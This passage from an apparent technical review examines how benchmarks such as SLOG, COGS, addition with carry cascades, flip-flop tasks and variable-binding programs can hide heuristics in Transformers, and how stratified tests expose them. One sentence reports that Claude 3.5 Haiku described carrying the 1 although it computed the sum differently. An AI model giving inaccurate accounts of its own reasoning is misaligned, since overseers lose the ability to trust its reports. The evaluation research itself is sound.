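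The T5 and LLaMA scores date from 2023, when Li and colleagues tested the base version of T5 and the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, both small even then. Wei still used these scores for comparison in July 2026, but they are weak evidence about current large models. Specialised methods have improved since. *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations* (2024) reports gains of 8 and 14 points over T5 on centre embedding of depth 5 or more, using a simpler output format. With a stronger language model supplying its word representations, Wei's parser reaches 90.7% overall and 99.3% on deep centre embedding, but its accuracy on sentences like "The cat that froze smiled" falls to 52.0%.

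### Heuristics inside a category

A category average can be as misleading as an overall average. T5's 53.8% on modified indirect objects combines three constructions with very different scores, which the table shows alongside those for the related subject category.

| Sentence | T5 | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| A fish was given to a cat on the mat | 97.5 | 98.2 |
| Emma gave a fish to a cat on the mat | 50.5 | 75.5 |
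| Emma gave a cat on the mat a fish | 9.7 | 36.3 |
| A cat on a mat ate a fish | 0.8 | 28.9 |

The errors suggest two partial heuristics. One links a verb to the nearest noun. In "A cat on the mat froze", the models often interpret the mat as what froze. This heuristic causes no errors in the first two sentences, where the extra noun comes at the end, but it fails in the last two, where "mat" separates a verb from the noun it needs. The other heuristic attaches a prepositional phrase to the noun right after the verb. It is always right in training, where only direct objects have modifiers. In the second sentence, it wrongly attaches "on the mat" to the fish instead of the cat.

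*Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (Wei, 2026) reports an even sharper division in another system, which learns its own rules for combining words. The system scored 41.4% on 1,000 questions containing a modified noun. When Wei sorted these questions into ten patterns, the system got every question right in six patterns (414 questions) and every question wrong in the other four (586 questions). It succeeded on questions about the subject, including passive ones, and failed on active questions about an object.

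The training set that Li and colleagues describe contains simple questions, including "What did Emma see?", an active question about an object, although Wei attributes the failures to a lack of any questions in training. The system must therefore be failing to extend a pattern it has seen. Explaining an extrapolation failure requires checking the training data as well as the list of test categories.

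### Failures caused by the output format

A model can capture a sentence's meaning and still get its formula wrong. Wu and colleagues argue that this happens often in COGS, which accepts only one exact string as correct. COGS numbers its variables by word position, so a sentence longer than any in training requires numbers the model has never produced. The choice of number doesn't affect the meaning, since x47 would work as well as x3 if used consistently.

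Even trivial changes in notation can affect scores. Each variable in COGS is written as a letter, an underscore and a number. When Wu and colleagues dropped the letter and underscore, a small Transformer (the type of network behind most language models) improved from 62% to 81% on one lexical category.

Results on sentences like "The cake on the table burned" are harder to interpret. In training, modified nouns come late in the sentence and have high numbers. Wu and colleagues moved some modified objects to the front and inserted filler words ("The box in the tent Emma was um um lended"), so that modified nouns also appeared early. The Transformer's accuracy on modified subjects rose from 0% to 20.5%. In another experiment, they added a different kind of modifier, as in "A leaf painting the spaceship froze", and gave it the same label in the formula as prepositional phrases. Accuracy rose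 to 82.7%.

The first gain is good evidence that the format caused some of the failures, because the filler words change positions without showing the model a modified subject. The second experiment, however, puts modified subjects in the training data, which removes much of what the split was supposed to withhold. The Transformer also averages only 4.5% on this category in ReCOGS, the corrected benchmark that Wu and colleagues built with random variable numbers and a more lenient comparison.

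SLOG addresses some of the same problems. Its training set includes 200 modified nouns standing alone, such as "the cat on the table", which have low numbers. SLOG also sorts the parts of each formula and renames its variables before comparing it with the correct one. This raised T5's overall score from 23.4% to 40.6%, and its score on questions like "Who was helped by Emma?" from 20.3% to 100%. Its score on prepositional phrases modifying subjects rose only from 0.0% to 0.8%. Format therefore explains all of T5's failure on those questions but almost none of its failure on modified subjects.

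Poor training settings can also make a model look less capable than it is. Wu and colleagues report that Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber raised a model's COGS score from 35% to 81% in *The Devil is in the Detail* (2021), mainly by changing how the model represents word positions and how long it trains. The improved model scored 95% on the lexical categories but still scored 0% on all three structural ones.

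### Whether the training data settle the answer

Wu and colleagues raise a more basic objection. A learner who has only ever seen modified objects might reasonably conclude that subjects can't have modifiers. Many languages treat subjects and objects differently in other respects, so the training data don't force the answer the tester expects. SLOG's standalone nouns partly answer this objection by showing that a modified noun needn't be an object, but they don't show one as a subject.

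*Compositional Generalization via Structural Identification in a Category-Theoretic Framework* (Maeda, Seiller and Oseki, 2026) measures this without training a model. It counts a COGS test sentence as supported if the training data contain its pattern of grammatical positions and each of its words in a matching position. It then varies which positions count as matching. If every position counts as distinct, the training data support 2.5% of the modified-subject items. If a learner looks only at a word's immediate grammatical relation and treats agents, themes and recipients as interchangeable, the figure is 92%.

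The same assumptions support 99.8% of the items with deeply nested clauses but only 22% of those with deeply nested prepositional phrases. To support nearly all of the latter, a learner would also have to treat "in", "on" and "beside" as one relation. Maeda and colleagues chose these assumptions by hand, so the figures don't establish what a reasonable learner would assume. They do show that a model may fail on a withheld structure because it made a different assumption, not because it lacks a general procedure for the sentences it was taught.

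### Structures already seen in pretraining

An extrapolation split depends on control over the training data, which a tester loses with a pretrained model. T5 and LLaMA were pretrained on large amounts of English before Li and colleagues trained them on SLOG, and ordinary English contains many sentences like "The cake on the table burned". Withheld words have the same problem, as Kim, Linzen and Smolensky pointed out in 2022. In one COGS category, the name "Paula" appears in training only by itself, and the test puts it into sentences. A pretrained model's earlier training data probably included many sentences with "Paula" as the subject.

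Li and colleagues concede that they can't tell whether a pretrained model succeeds by combining familiar parts or because it has seen the structure before. LLaMA's score of 28.9% on modified subjects is therefore weak evidence of generalization. T5's score of 0.8% is easier to interpret, because T5 failed even though any earlier exposure should have made the task easier.

One remedy is to train from scratch, as Wu and colleagues did in their main experiments. Another is to test structures that are rare in real text. Centre embedding beyond three levels hardly ever occurs, so the deep items in SLOG are probably new even to a pretrained model. T5 and LLaMA both scored 0% on them, but these items are also very long, which is a separate source of difficulty.

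### Separating length from depth

T5's score falls from 93.1% on prepositional phrases of depth 3 to 16.6% at depths 5 to 12. To find out how much of this drop is due to length, Li and colleagues divided the deep items at 229 tokens (words or symbols), the length of the longest formula in training. T5 scored 37.0% on items within that limit and LLaMA scored 46.0%, but both scored 0% on longer items. T5's scores imply that about 55% of the deep items were over the limit, since a score of 37.0% on the other 45% gives about 16.6% overall.

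The fall from 93.1% to 37.0% suggests that depth matters as well, but differences in length may explain some of it. Centre embedding produces longer formulas than prepositional phrases at the same depth, so it probably supplied the longest training examples. A 200-token prepositional item would be within the overall length limit but longer than any prepositional training example.

Wu and colleagues joined existing COGS training examples into longer ones, which gave the models practice with length without adding deeper nesting. Accuracy on the nested categories rose above the best published results. Much of the models' apparent difficulty with depth in COGS was therefore due to length.

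Length and depth together define four cells, and a complete test needs items in all of them.

| | Length seen in training | Longer than in training |
|---|---|---|
| **Depth seen in training** | ordinary test items | several shallow sentences joined together |
| **Deeper than in training** | deep items with short formulas | deep items with long formulas |

A simple first step is a threshold split, in which the tester picks a value of one feature, trains only on examples up to that value, and reports accuracy in bands above it. This works for any numeric feature, including the search distances in graph problems discussed later. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, used threshold splits on nested arithmetic such as add(square(double(2)), 1), where only the last digit of each result counts. They made one split by the length of the written-out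 calculation and another by the depth of nested calls.

They compared two ways of training the same small Transformer. In the first, the model writes the whole calculation as one continuous text. In the second, it starts a new text for each subproblem and returns only the answer. With a training limit of 595 tokens, the accuracy percentages were as follows.

| Length of calculation, as a multiple of the limit | One continuous text | Fresh text for each subproblem |
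|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1.0 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| 1.0–1.25 | 79.0 | 99.3 |
| 1.25–1.5 | 24.5 | 99.3 |
| 1.5–2.0 | 14.2 | 99.6 |
| Over 5 | 9.7 | 76.4 |

The models were indistinguishable below the limit. Just above it, the first model's accuracy dropped towards the 10% expected from guessing digits at random. On the depth split, where the limit was ten levels, it declined more gradually, while the second model stayed accurate.

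Limiting either length or depth doesn't hold the other constant, because some functions in this task call themselves repeatedly, which makes a calculation both longer and deeper. Yang and colleagues checked one such overlap. The second model's accuracy on the longest calculations might have fallen because some subproblems were longer than any in training. When they kept only calculations whose subproblems all had familiar lengths, accuracy rose from 76.4% to 85.0%. On the depth split, every subproblem already had a familiar length.

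Poor accuracy above a limit doesn't show which rule a model follows, so Yang and colleagues also planted heuristics in the training data. In one experiment, a number from deep inside the calculation always equalled the final answer during training but not in the test. The model that writes one continuous text scored 100% on new items that kept this pattern and 7.0% on items that broke it, where it gave the planted number as its answer 92.7% of the time. The other model, which has no access to that number when it produces the final answer, scored 87.3%.

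## Addition: when the items that matter are rare

SLOG and COGS keep the hard structures out of training on purpose. In integer addition, random sampling unintentionally has a similar effect, because the hardest sums rarely come up in training or testing. Addition is also simple enough that we can calculate a given heuristic's score in advance.

### Carries and cascades

The school method adds 555 and 446 from right to left. The units digits sum to 11, which gives a 1 and a carry of 1. The tens digits sum to 9, and the carry makes 10, which gives a 0 and another carry of 1. The same thing happens in the hundreds, so the answer is 1001. The first digit of the answer therefore depends on the units digits, three places away.

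A column passes on a carry only if its two digits sum to 9. If they sum to 10 or more, the column produces a carry whether or not one arrives, and if they sum to 8 or less, it absorbs any carry that arrives. A cascade is a carry that passes through one or more columns whose digits sum to 9. In 555 + 446, the carry from the ones column passes through two.

Language models usually write a number from left to right, so they must produce the first digit before the others. To get it right, they have to determine whether a cascade of carries will reach it.

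### A model that looks two columns to the right

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, trained a small Transformer to add five-digit numbers and worked out how it did so. The model has one layer with three attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. For a digit in the middle of the answer, one head adds the two digits in that column and keeps only the last digit of the sum. Another checks whether the next column to the right produces a carry or sums to 9. The third checks whether the column after that produces a carry.

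To test the first head's role, Quirke and Barez replaced its activity with its average over many sums. The model's loss (a measure of error) on sums without carries rose from 0.05 to 3.7. Doing the same to either of the other heads raised the loss only to 0.08.

Together, the heads implement a partial heuristic. It carries 1 into a column if the next column to the right sums to 10 or more, or if that column sums to 9 and the one after it sums to 10 or more. This works for 45 + 55, where the carry passes through one 9, but fails for 445 + 555, where it passes through two, because no head attends that far to the right. Quirke and Barez predicted this failure from their analysis and then confirmed it.

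A follow-up, *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024; latest version July 2026), reports that the model still gets about 99% of its answers right.

### How a random test hides the failure

Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 10 sum to 9 and 45 sum to 10 or more, so the probabilities are 0.10 and 0.45. A carry passes through at least two 9s if one column sums to 10 or more and the next two columns to its left both sum to 9. In a five-digit sum, such a run can start in the units, the tens or the hundreds, and there is no room for two of them. The probability is therefore

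3 × 0.45 × 0.10² = 1.35%.

A model that fails on all of these sums and gets all others right scores 98.65%. For at least three 9s, there are only two possible starting columns, so the probability is 2 × 0.45 × 0.10³ = 0.09%, or nine items in 10,000.

The table compares random sampling with a balanced test that has 200 items for each cascade length. Each example differs from the one above it by one digit. The last two columns give the accuracy of the two-column heuristic and of a model that adds correctly except for random slips.

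| 9s in the longest cascade | Example | Per million random sums | In a balanced test of 1,000 | Two-column heuristic | Exact addition with slips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12345 + 23446 | 826,075 | 200 | 100% | 98.65% |
| 1 | 12345 + 23456 | 160,425 | 200 | 100% | 98.65% |
| 2 | 12345 + 23656 | 12,600 | 200 | 0% | 98.65% |
| 3 | 12345 + 27656 | 855 | 200 | 0% | 98.65% |
| 4 | 12345 + 87656 | 45 | 200 | 0% | 98.65% |
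| **Score, random test** | | | | **98.65%** | **98.65%** |
| **Score, balanced test** | | | | **40%** | **98.65%** |

When Quirke and colleagues trained a one-layer model again, it made 12,621 errors in a million sums. They don't say how they drew the sums, but if they drew them at random, the heuristic predicts 13,500 errors, which is slightly too many. The model may do a little better than predicted on the first two digits of the answer, where it uses a different procedure that Quirke and Barez did not work out. The count is even closer to the 12,600 sums with exactly two 9s, but the total doesn't show which sums the model got wrong.

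The one-layer model's measured error rate fits the two-column heuristic much better than a heuristic that looks only one column to the right. Quirke and colleagues describe the model as if it checked only the neighbouring column, and they give 0901 as its answer to 555 + 446. The one-column heuristic does produce 0901, whereas the two-column heuristic produces 0001. But the one-column heuristic would fail on every cascade, causing about 174,000 errors per million.

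A balanced test also needs sums with columns that add to 9 but no carry, such as 12341 + 23656. A model that treated every run of 9s as a cascade would get all the cascades right and fail on these sums, much as a model that always answered "not entailed" would pass the half of HANS where the heuristics are wrong. The column where the cascade starts should also vary, since a model may treat the top digits differently. Five-digit numbers limit this variation, because a cascade through four 9s can start only in the units.

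### More cascades in training, and a second layer

A model can fail on rare items even after seeing plenty of them in training. Quirke and Barez had already added extra cascades to their one-layer model's training data, and Quirke and colleagues found that adding more made training faster but no more successful. Extra attention heads didn't help either. The smallest model that did much better had two layers with three heads each.

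*Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers* (Kruthoff, 2024) also found that one layer was not enough. It divided three-digit sums into five classes by where the carries occur. One-layer models never became perfect, while all six two-layer models did. But every answer in this dataset is below 1,000, so a carry can pass through at most one 9, and the perfect scores don't show whether the models can handle longer cascades.

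Kruthoff also used the classes to find the part of the model that adds the carry. After Kruthoff switched off the last component of a two-layer model, the digits of sums without carries were still 90% to 96% correct, but digits that needed a carry were too low by exactly one in 86% to 100% of cases.

Quirke and colleagues trained 46 small models to add, subtract or do both, with numbers of 5 to 15 digits. They altered 60% of the training data to include more hard cases, for example by changing digits so that some columns summed to 9. Twenty-nine of the models, including 13 of the 15 two-layer models trained only on addition, made fewer than 10 errors in a million test questions.

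For long numbers, this standard is less demanding than it looks. If the test sums are random, fewer than two in a million ten-digit sums (about 4 × 0.45 × 0.10⁶) have a carry that passes through six or more columns whose digits add up to 9. A model that failed on all of these would still meet the standard. Quirke and colleagues report that their models solve sums such as 5555555555 + 4444444448, where the carry passes through nine such columns, but their best evidence comes from examining the models' internal computations.

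### The exact algorithm, and checks that the models use it

By studying the accurate models, Quirke and colleagues derived a left-to-right algorithm that handles cascades of any length. It first labels each column by whether it produces a carry:

- "yes" if the digits sum to 10 or more
- "no" if they sum to 8 or less
- "uncertain" if they sum to 9, except in the units column, where 9 means "no" because no carry can arrive

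The first label from the left that isn't "uncertain" determines whether a carry leaves a group of columns. For 555 + 446 the labels are uncertain, uncertain, yes, so the first digit of the answer is 1. For 555 + 444 they are uncertain, uncertain, no, so there is no carry and the answer is 999. The one-layer model's heuristic uses the same procedure but checks only two columns, and defaults to "no" if both are uncertain.

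An automated search found the parts this algorithm requires in all 27 accurate models that can add. Quirke and colleagues then intervened causally in four of them. When they changed only the carry that decides a digit, that digit of the answer changed as expected under the algorithm, and control changes had no such effect. In a five-digit model, they also kept 48 of the 152 components and replaced the activity of the rest with averages. The model retained 94% of its accuracy, but it retained none when the 48 components were chosen at random. With a harsher replacement, the model retained only 62% of its accuracy with the original 48 components.

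These checks are incomplete. The detailed interventions cover only four models and don't establish that any single head selects the column that decides the carry. Quirke and colleagues also couldn't determine where the carry information comes from in long numbers. Even so, the evidence concerns cascades that a random test would almost never contain.

### One column of lookahead in language models

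General-purpose language models seem to have had a similar weakness. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) tested Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, two small language models that write numbers one digit at a time. They made five sets of 100 three-digit sums, one for each way a carry can affect the first digit of the answer. The models usually got this digit right, but they were much less accurate when the tens digits summed to 9, whether a carry arrived from the units (246 + 155) or not (256 + 142). Baeumel and colleagues concluded that the models look one column ahead and, if that column sums to 9, guess whether it will produce a carry.

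They also argue that this heuristic explains the models' overall accuracy, but their calculation wrongly treats the 19 possible sums of two digits, from 0 to 18, as equally likely. This gives an expected accuracy of 97.4% for the first digit, compared with 97.1% for Gemma and 94.6% for Mistral. The heuristic has to guess when the sum is 9, which happens about 10% of the time with random digits, so it should score only 95%. Gemma reached 98.0% with one solved example in its prompt, so it must have been right on at least 80% of those items. It seems to have had some information about the units digits. The stratified results show where the errors are concentrated, but Gemma did better on those items than the heuristic would.

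Baeumel and colleagues also made the hard case more common by adding more numbers at once. With four numbers, a column can receive a carry of up to 3, so looking one column ahead doesn't settle the carry when that column's sum ends in 7, 8 or 9. That happens in 30% of random items, compared with 10% for two numbers. As expected, the models became less accurate as the number of terms grew.

Llama-3-8B, which writes three digits at a time, had the same difficulty when it had to write a six-digit answer in two parts. It often got the last digit of the first part wrong if the carry came from more than one column to its right. All three models are small and date from 2023 or 2024, and Baeumel and colleagues did not test larger ones. The models had to answer without writing out any steps.

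### Lookup tables and estimates

A test based on cascades suits models that work column by column, but not all models do. Llama3-8B relies instead on the many small rules that Nikankin and colleagues found. They examined the 3,200 most important neurons for each arithmetic operation and matched 91% of them to a recognisable pattern in the numbers. This is compatible with the findings on six-digit sums because their study used only numbers up to 1,000, which the model reads and writes in one piece. They warn that models that handle one digit at a time might work differently.

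They also found that, on average, more of the model's rules applied to the problems it got wrong than to those it got right, but together the rules gave the right answer slightly less support. This makes it hard to design strata for such a model, since no single feature of a problem identifies the errors.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, is another example. Quirke and colleagues point out that it combines lookup tables with estimates of magnitude instead of using a clean column-by-column algorithm. For 36 + 59, one part estimates that the answer is near 92. Another part has memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the two gives 95. When researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described carrying the 1, so a model's own explanation is not a reliable guide to its method.

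Cascades don't especially matter for this strategy. Numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart, so the last digit and an estimate that is off by less than 5 are enough to determine the answer. If the estimate is always that good for two-digit numbers, the strategy is a general algorithm for them. For longer numbers, estimating that closely is much harder, and the last digit doesn't help with the digits in the middle. A test for this strategy should therefore vary the length of the numbers and measure errors in each digit separately.

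### Remembering a single bit

Rare items can also expose errors in a task much simpler than addition. In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) trained models on sequences built from three instructions (write, read and ignore), each followed by a 0 or a 1. After "read", the model must give the digit that followed the most recent "write". In "write 0, ignore 1, ignore 0, read", the answer is 0. This is almost the same as the toy task of returning the last value of x.

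The training sequences had 256 instructions each. The first was always "write" and the last always "read", and the rest were "ignore" with probability 0.8 and "write" or "read" with probability 0.1 each. Nearly all the Transformers made no errors on 1,000 new sequences from the same sampler, which contained 26,508 reads. Liu and colleagues then changed the sampler to produce two further tests, each with about 350,000 reads:

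- **Sparse sequences**, with 98% "ignore", so that the last write is often far away.
- **Dense sequences**, with only 10% "ignore", so that there are many earlier writes to confuse with the last one.

The Transformers made scattered errors on both. The number varied widely between training runs and even between stages of the same run.

The ordinary test missed the errors on distant writes because it contained almost no reads that depend on them. Under the training sampler, the chance that none of the 100 instructions before a late read is a write is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. Many reads come too early in the sequence to have such a gap, so the whole ordinary test should contain fewer than one of these cases. In the sparse test, about a quarter of the reads are that far from the last write.

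Distance can't be the only problem, because the models also failed on dense sequences, where the last write is usually close. A model that looked only at the most recent instructions would do well there. A test that varied only the distance would have missed this second weakness.

A neural network can learn this task. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time and updates a memory, made no errors in any of 100 training runs, with a twentieth of the training data. Liu and colleagues also prove that a two-layer Transformer can represent a correct solution. In their experiments on more than 10,000 Transformers, changes to the architecture and training method sometimes reduced the errors a hundredfold but never reliably eliminated them. Training on a mixture of ordinary, sparse and dense sequences worked best, and 6 of 25 such runs made no errors on the tests. Because this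 mixture included the rare cases, these runs are weaker evidence of how the models would handle other unfamiliar sequences.

The Transformers' errors look different from those of the one-layer adder, whose heuristic fails on every cascade through two or more 9s. The Transformers were right on most of the sparse sequences, and their errors point to a roughly correct procedure that sometimes retrieves the wrong digit. Liu and colleagues suggest that similar slips cause some of the reasoning errors in large language models, but they did not test this.

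## Tracing variables in short programs: depth, position and distractors together

In the flip-flop task, a model has to find one value among many irrelevant ones. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) trains a small Transformer on a task that also takes several steps, because the model may have to follow a chain of variables to reach the value.

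Their programs have 17 lines. Each of the first 16 gives a letter either a digit or the value of an earlier letter, and the last line is a query for one letter. Here is an invented example:

```
 1  k = 4
 2  r = 7
 3  b = 2
 4  m = b
 5  t = k
 6  w = m
 7  d = t
 8  g = 9
 9  s = m
10  h = d
11  f = s
12  p = 5
13  c = r
14  n = h
15  y = g
16  v = n
17  #w:
```

Line 6 sets w to m, line 4 sets m to b, and line 3 sets b to 2, so the answer is 2 and the reasoning depth is three. The other 13 lines are distractors. Two of them (s = m and f = s) branch off from the chain that leads to w, and the other eleven belong to separate chains. Only the separate chains can lead to a wrong answer, because they start from 4, 7, 9 and 5, while s and f also equal 2.

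The same 16 lines make very different test items depending on which variable is queried. If the query is h, the chain has four assignments (h = d, d = t, t = k, k = 4) and the answer is on line 1. If the query is p, the chain has one assignment and the answer is on line 12.

### How the sampler builds a program

The sampler writes each program from the top down. The first line always contains a digit, because there is no earlier letter. Each later line has a 30% chance of containing a digit and a 70% chance of containing an earlier letter. The sampler is more likely to extend long chains, because it chooses the letter with probability proportional to the cube of its chain's length. If a program so far has one chain of three assignments and one of a single assignment, the next reference extends the longer chain 27 times out of 28. The sampler picks the query letter with the same weighting.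 It then discards some programs so that depths one to four are equally common.

Wu and colleagues chose this procedure after models in early experiments learned shortcuts. With a simpler sampler, for example, a model could learn to return the digit that begins the longest chain. The weighting produces several long chains in one program, so this rule often fails. In the example above, the rule returns 4, but the correct answer is 2.

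### Three phases of training

The model had no prior training on language or code before it was trained on 450,000 programs. Its accuracy on 49,000 test programs rose in two jumps.

For the first 800 training steps, accuracy was about 12%. The model had learned that the answer is a digit, but little else. Picking at random from the digits in the program would have scored higher, since an average program contains only five or six.

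Accuracy then jumped to 56% and stayed near that level until about step 14,000. In this phase, the model was right over 90% of the time when the answer was on line 1 and about 65% of the time when it was on line 2. Wu and colleagues attribute this to two heuristics, "return the digit on line 1" and "return the digit on line 2, if there is one". The first can't explain the 65% by itself, because when the answer is on line 2, it is right only if both lines contain the same digit. The model must have had some way of choosing between the two lines that worked better than always preferring line 1.

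In the third phase, accuracy climbed again, to above 99.9%. Five more runs with different random seeds went through the same three phases. In another run, Wu and colleagues held out 10% of the letter-digit pairings from the training set, and the model did about as well. This rules out memorised pairings as the explanation, but the model could still be using a rule about positions.

*Syntax vs. Semantics* (Zhao and Du, 2026) offers a possible explanation for why the heuristics came first. Zhao and Du argue that a model learns to attend to the right token at a rate proportional to the attention that token already receives, so once attention has settled on a frequent surface pattern, the signal for learning anything else is very weak. They observed that a small Transformer trained on variable assignments first attended to symbols such as "=" and only later to the variables. A fixed line of the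 program is a different kind of surface pattern, so the explanation fits the line heuristics only by analogy.

### Why deeper chains looked easier

During the second phase, the model was more accurate on programs with longer chains, even though it had not yet learned to reliably follow chains of any length. A tester who had grouped the results only by depth might have concluded that the model could follow long chains but had trouble with short ones.

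The pattern comes from the sampler. A chain that starts early has more lines in which to grow, and the weighting also favours it. A four-step chain needs three more lines after its digit, so its answer must be on line 13 or earlier, while the answer to a one-step query can be on any line. The answers to deep queries therefore tend to be on the first two lines, where the heuristics work.

The table below illustrates the effect with invented counts for 1,000 programs. The accuracies for lines 1 and 2 match those in the second phase, and the 10% for later lines is the accuracy expected from guessing among ten digits. Within each column, accuracy is the same at every depth.

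| Assignments in the chain | Answer on line 1 | Answer on line 2 | Answer on lines 3–16 | Accuracy at this depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 20 | 190 | 27% |
| 2 | 100 | 40 | 110 | 51% |
| 3 | 150 | 50 | 50 | 69% |
| 4 | 175 | 50 | 25 | 77% |
| **Accuracy at this position** | **90%** | **65%** | **10%** | **56%** |

The accuracy in each row is a weighted average of the accuracies at the three positions, and only the weights change from row to row. If every depth had equal numbers of programs in the three position groups, each row would be 55%.

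Grouping by position alone would not show what accuracy depends on either. Suppose another system's accuracy depended only on depth, and was 27%, 51%, 69% and 77% at the four depths. On the same 1,000 programs, it would score about 65% for line 1, 62% for line 2 and 43% for the later lines, which looks like a mild preference for early lines. To tell the two systems apart, the tester has to group the programs by depth and position together. On one-step programs with the answer on line 1, the positional system scores 90% and the depth-driven system scores 27%.

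Wu and colleagues balanced the dataset by depth, but not by position within each depth. Their weighting may even have worsened the imbalance in position, because it gives an early start a larger advantage. A sampler that blocks one heuristic can make another more successful.

### Two routes in the finished model

After training, the model's accuracy was high at every depth and on every line. To find out how it worked, Wu and colleagues used causal interventions. In the program above, they would change line 3 to b = 6 and run the model on both versions. They would then copy the internal activity at one layer and one token from the altered run into the original run. If the output switches from 2 to 6, information about the digit was passing through that point.

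When the answer was below line 2, the digit moved along the chain. Attention heads in layers 6 and 7 handled the first step, heads in layers 7 to 9 handled the next two, and heads in the last layer moved the digit to the end of the query, where the model produces its answer. One head took part in both the second and third steps. This suggests that the model repeats a similar operation at each step instead of using a separate rule for each depth.

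When the answer was on line 1 and the chain had two, three or four steps, the digit instead skipped the variables in between and moved to the end of the query in one of the earliest layers. This is the line-1 heuristic from the second phase. At the end of training, interventions on this route still changed the answer in more than 80% of the programs with the answer on line 1, but the corresponding route for line 2 had faded. One-step programs with the answer on line 1 seemed to use both the line-1 route and the chain.

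The model had therefore kept a heuristic and added a tracing mechanism that overrides it where it would be wrong. The evidence for tracing is weakest for four-step chains, because the interventions followed the digit only through the second assignment and don't show how it reached the query. The model also doesn't seem to run the program line by line. When Wu and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read every variable's current value from the model's internal state, the best one got only 31% of the assigned values right.

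Crossing four depths with 16 lines gives 58 possible cells, because long chains can't start near the bottom. Perfect accuracy in all 58 is stronger evidence than an overall accuracy of 99.9%, because the sampler almost never produces a four-step chain that starts on line 13. But a model could be perfect in every cell and still use the shortcut on line 1, where it gives the right answer. A tester can expose the shortcut only by varying something that was constant in all the training programs.

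### Longer programs and longer chains

One such constant was the number of lines. Wu and colleagues tested the trained model on programs with 2 to 25 assignment lines instead of 16. When the answer was on line 2 or later, accuracy stayed high across these lengths. When it was on line 1, accuracy dropped sharply for programs with fewer than 14 lines or more than 17.

This result also clarifies what the heuristic was. A model that returned the digit on line 1 would still be right in a program of 10 or 25 lines. But changing the program's length changes the distance from the first line to the query, and this model encodes positions as distances between tokens. It probably learned a rule closer to "return the digit about 16 lines before the query", which always gave the same answer as the line 1 rule in the training programs.

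The tracing mechanism didn't compensate when the shortcut failed. Perhaps it never learned to handle the first line, since the shortcut already gave the right answer there and left few errors to learn from.

Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026), in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, provide independent evidence that mechanisms based on position work poorly at new lengths. They trained a small Transformer on each of two tasks with one to four steps. Each step in the counting task meant going back a given number of places, while each step in the letter task meant finding an earlier pair that began with a given letter. They then lengthened the inputs with symbols that the model could ignore. Accuracy on the letter task stayed above 90% up to 53 times the training length, but on the counting task the model barely generalized to longer inputs.

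Wu and colleagues also tested chains of up to 13 steps, although no query in training had needed more than four. Accuracy stayed high when the answer was below line 2 and fell with depth when it was on line 1. They describe line 2 inconsistently, counting it among the successes in the text but grouping it with line 1 in a caption.

The high scores on the longest chains are good evidence that the tracing mechanism isn't limited to four steps, but they cover only a narrow set of programs. If these programs also had 16 assignment lines, a 13-step chain could start only on lines 1 to 4 and would leave three lines for distractors, compared with 12 for a four-step chain. The deepest items would then have the fewest wrong answers to choose from. Keeping the number of distractors constant as depth increases requires longer programs, and the tester then has to separate the effect of length from that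 of depth, as with the nested sentences in SLOG.

### Other near-perfect models with hidden heuristics

In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) found a shortcut similar to the line-1 shortcut. They trained a Transformer on descriptions of coloured shapes, each linked to an item. Given a colour, the model had to find the shape and then the item. Its accuracy was perfect with up to eight shapes, the most it had seen in training, but averaged 37.2% with more. Using a method developed for large language models, they found that the model relied almost entirely on the order of the shapes. Large language models also retrieve some facts by position. Inserting meaningless tokens between the shapes during further training raised the average to 57.5%, and further training that included pictures of the shapes raised it to 69.5%.

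A heuristic can also survive without affecting ordinary answers at all. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small Transformers to recognise correctly nested brackets. In the training data, every string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets was also properly nested, so a model could learn to count or to check the nesting. All 270 models reached at least 99% on ordinary test strings. The researchers then tested them on strings with equal numbers of both brackets in an invalid order:

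| String | Equal numbers | Proper nesting | Starts with an opening bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| `())(()` | yes | no | yes |
| `))((` | yes | no | no |

Most models followed one of the first two rules, but a small group answered "yes" whenever the string started with an opening bracket. That rule would score only 75% on the ordinary test, so these models can't have been using it there. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule was left over from early training and the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. In support, they found that other models had briefly behaved as if they followed the rule during training. This behavior appeared at the end of training only in one-layer models trained without weight decay, a common technique that shrinks a model's internal numbers and may remove unused mechanisms.

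The timing of an improvement doesn't identify a mechanism either. Researchers often treat grokking, a late and sudden rise in accuracy on new items, as a sign that a model has found a general solution. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) describes a Transformer that grokked two-step questions without working out the intermediate fact in its middle layers, a step the intended solution requires. It was also worse at applying its ability to new facts than models that did work out the intermediate fact there.

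In larger models, competing mechanisms may cause errors that look like a missing ability. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) reports that some attention heads in language models favour the right next step while others favour a wrong one, and that switching off the heads that favour the wrong step can restore the correct answer. The paper proposes that this competition grows with the number of steps, which would make accuracy fall with depth even in a model that has the right mechanism.

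### Samplers that separate depth from position

Random padding can discourage positional rules by changing where assignments appear from one sequence to the next. Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) used it in *Assign and Add*, where a model reads assignments such as b = 17 and then adds two numbers or variables. They also withheld about 30% of the number pairs from training and kept certain variables out of the first or second place in the sum. On separate tests, the model scored 99.4% on the withheld pairs and 99.6% on variables in new places.

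In Wu and colleagues' task, padding would change the distance between the first digit and the query, but a rule that returns the first digit in the program would still work as often as before. To remove the rule's advantage, the sampler has to choose the depth and the line of the answer together, with equal numbers of programs for every possible combination, and then fill in the remaining lines.

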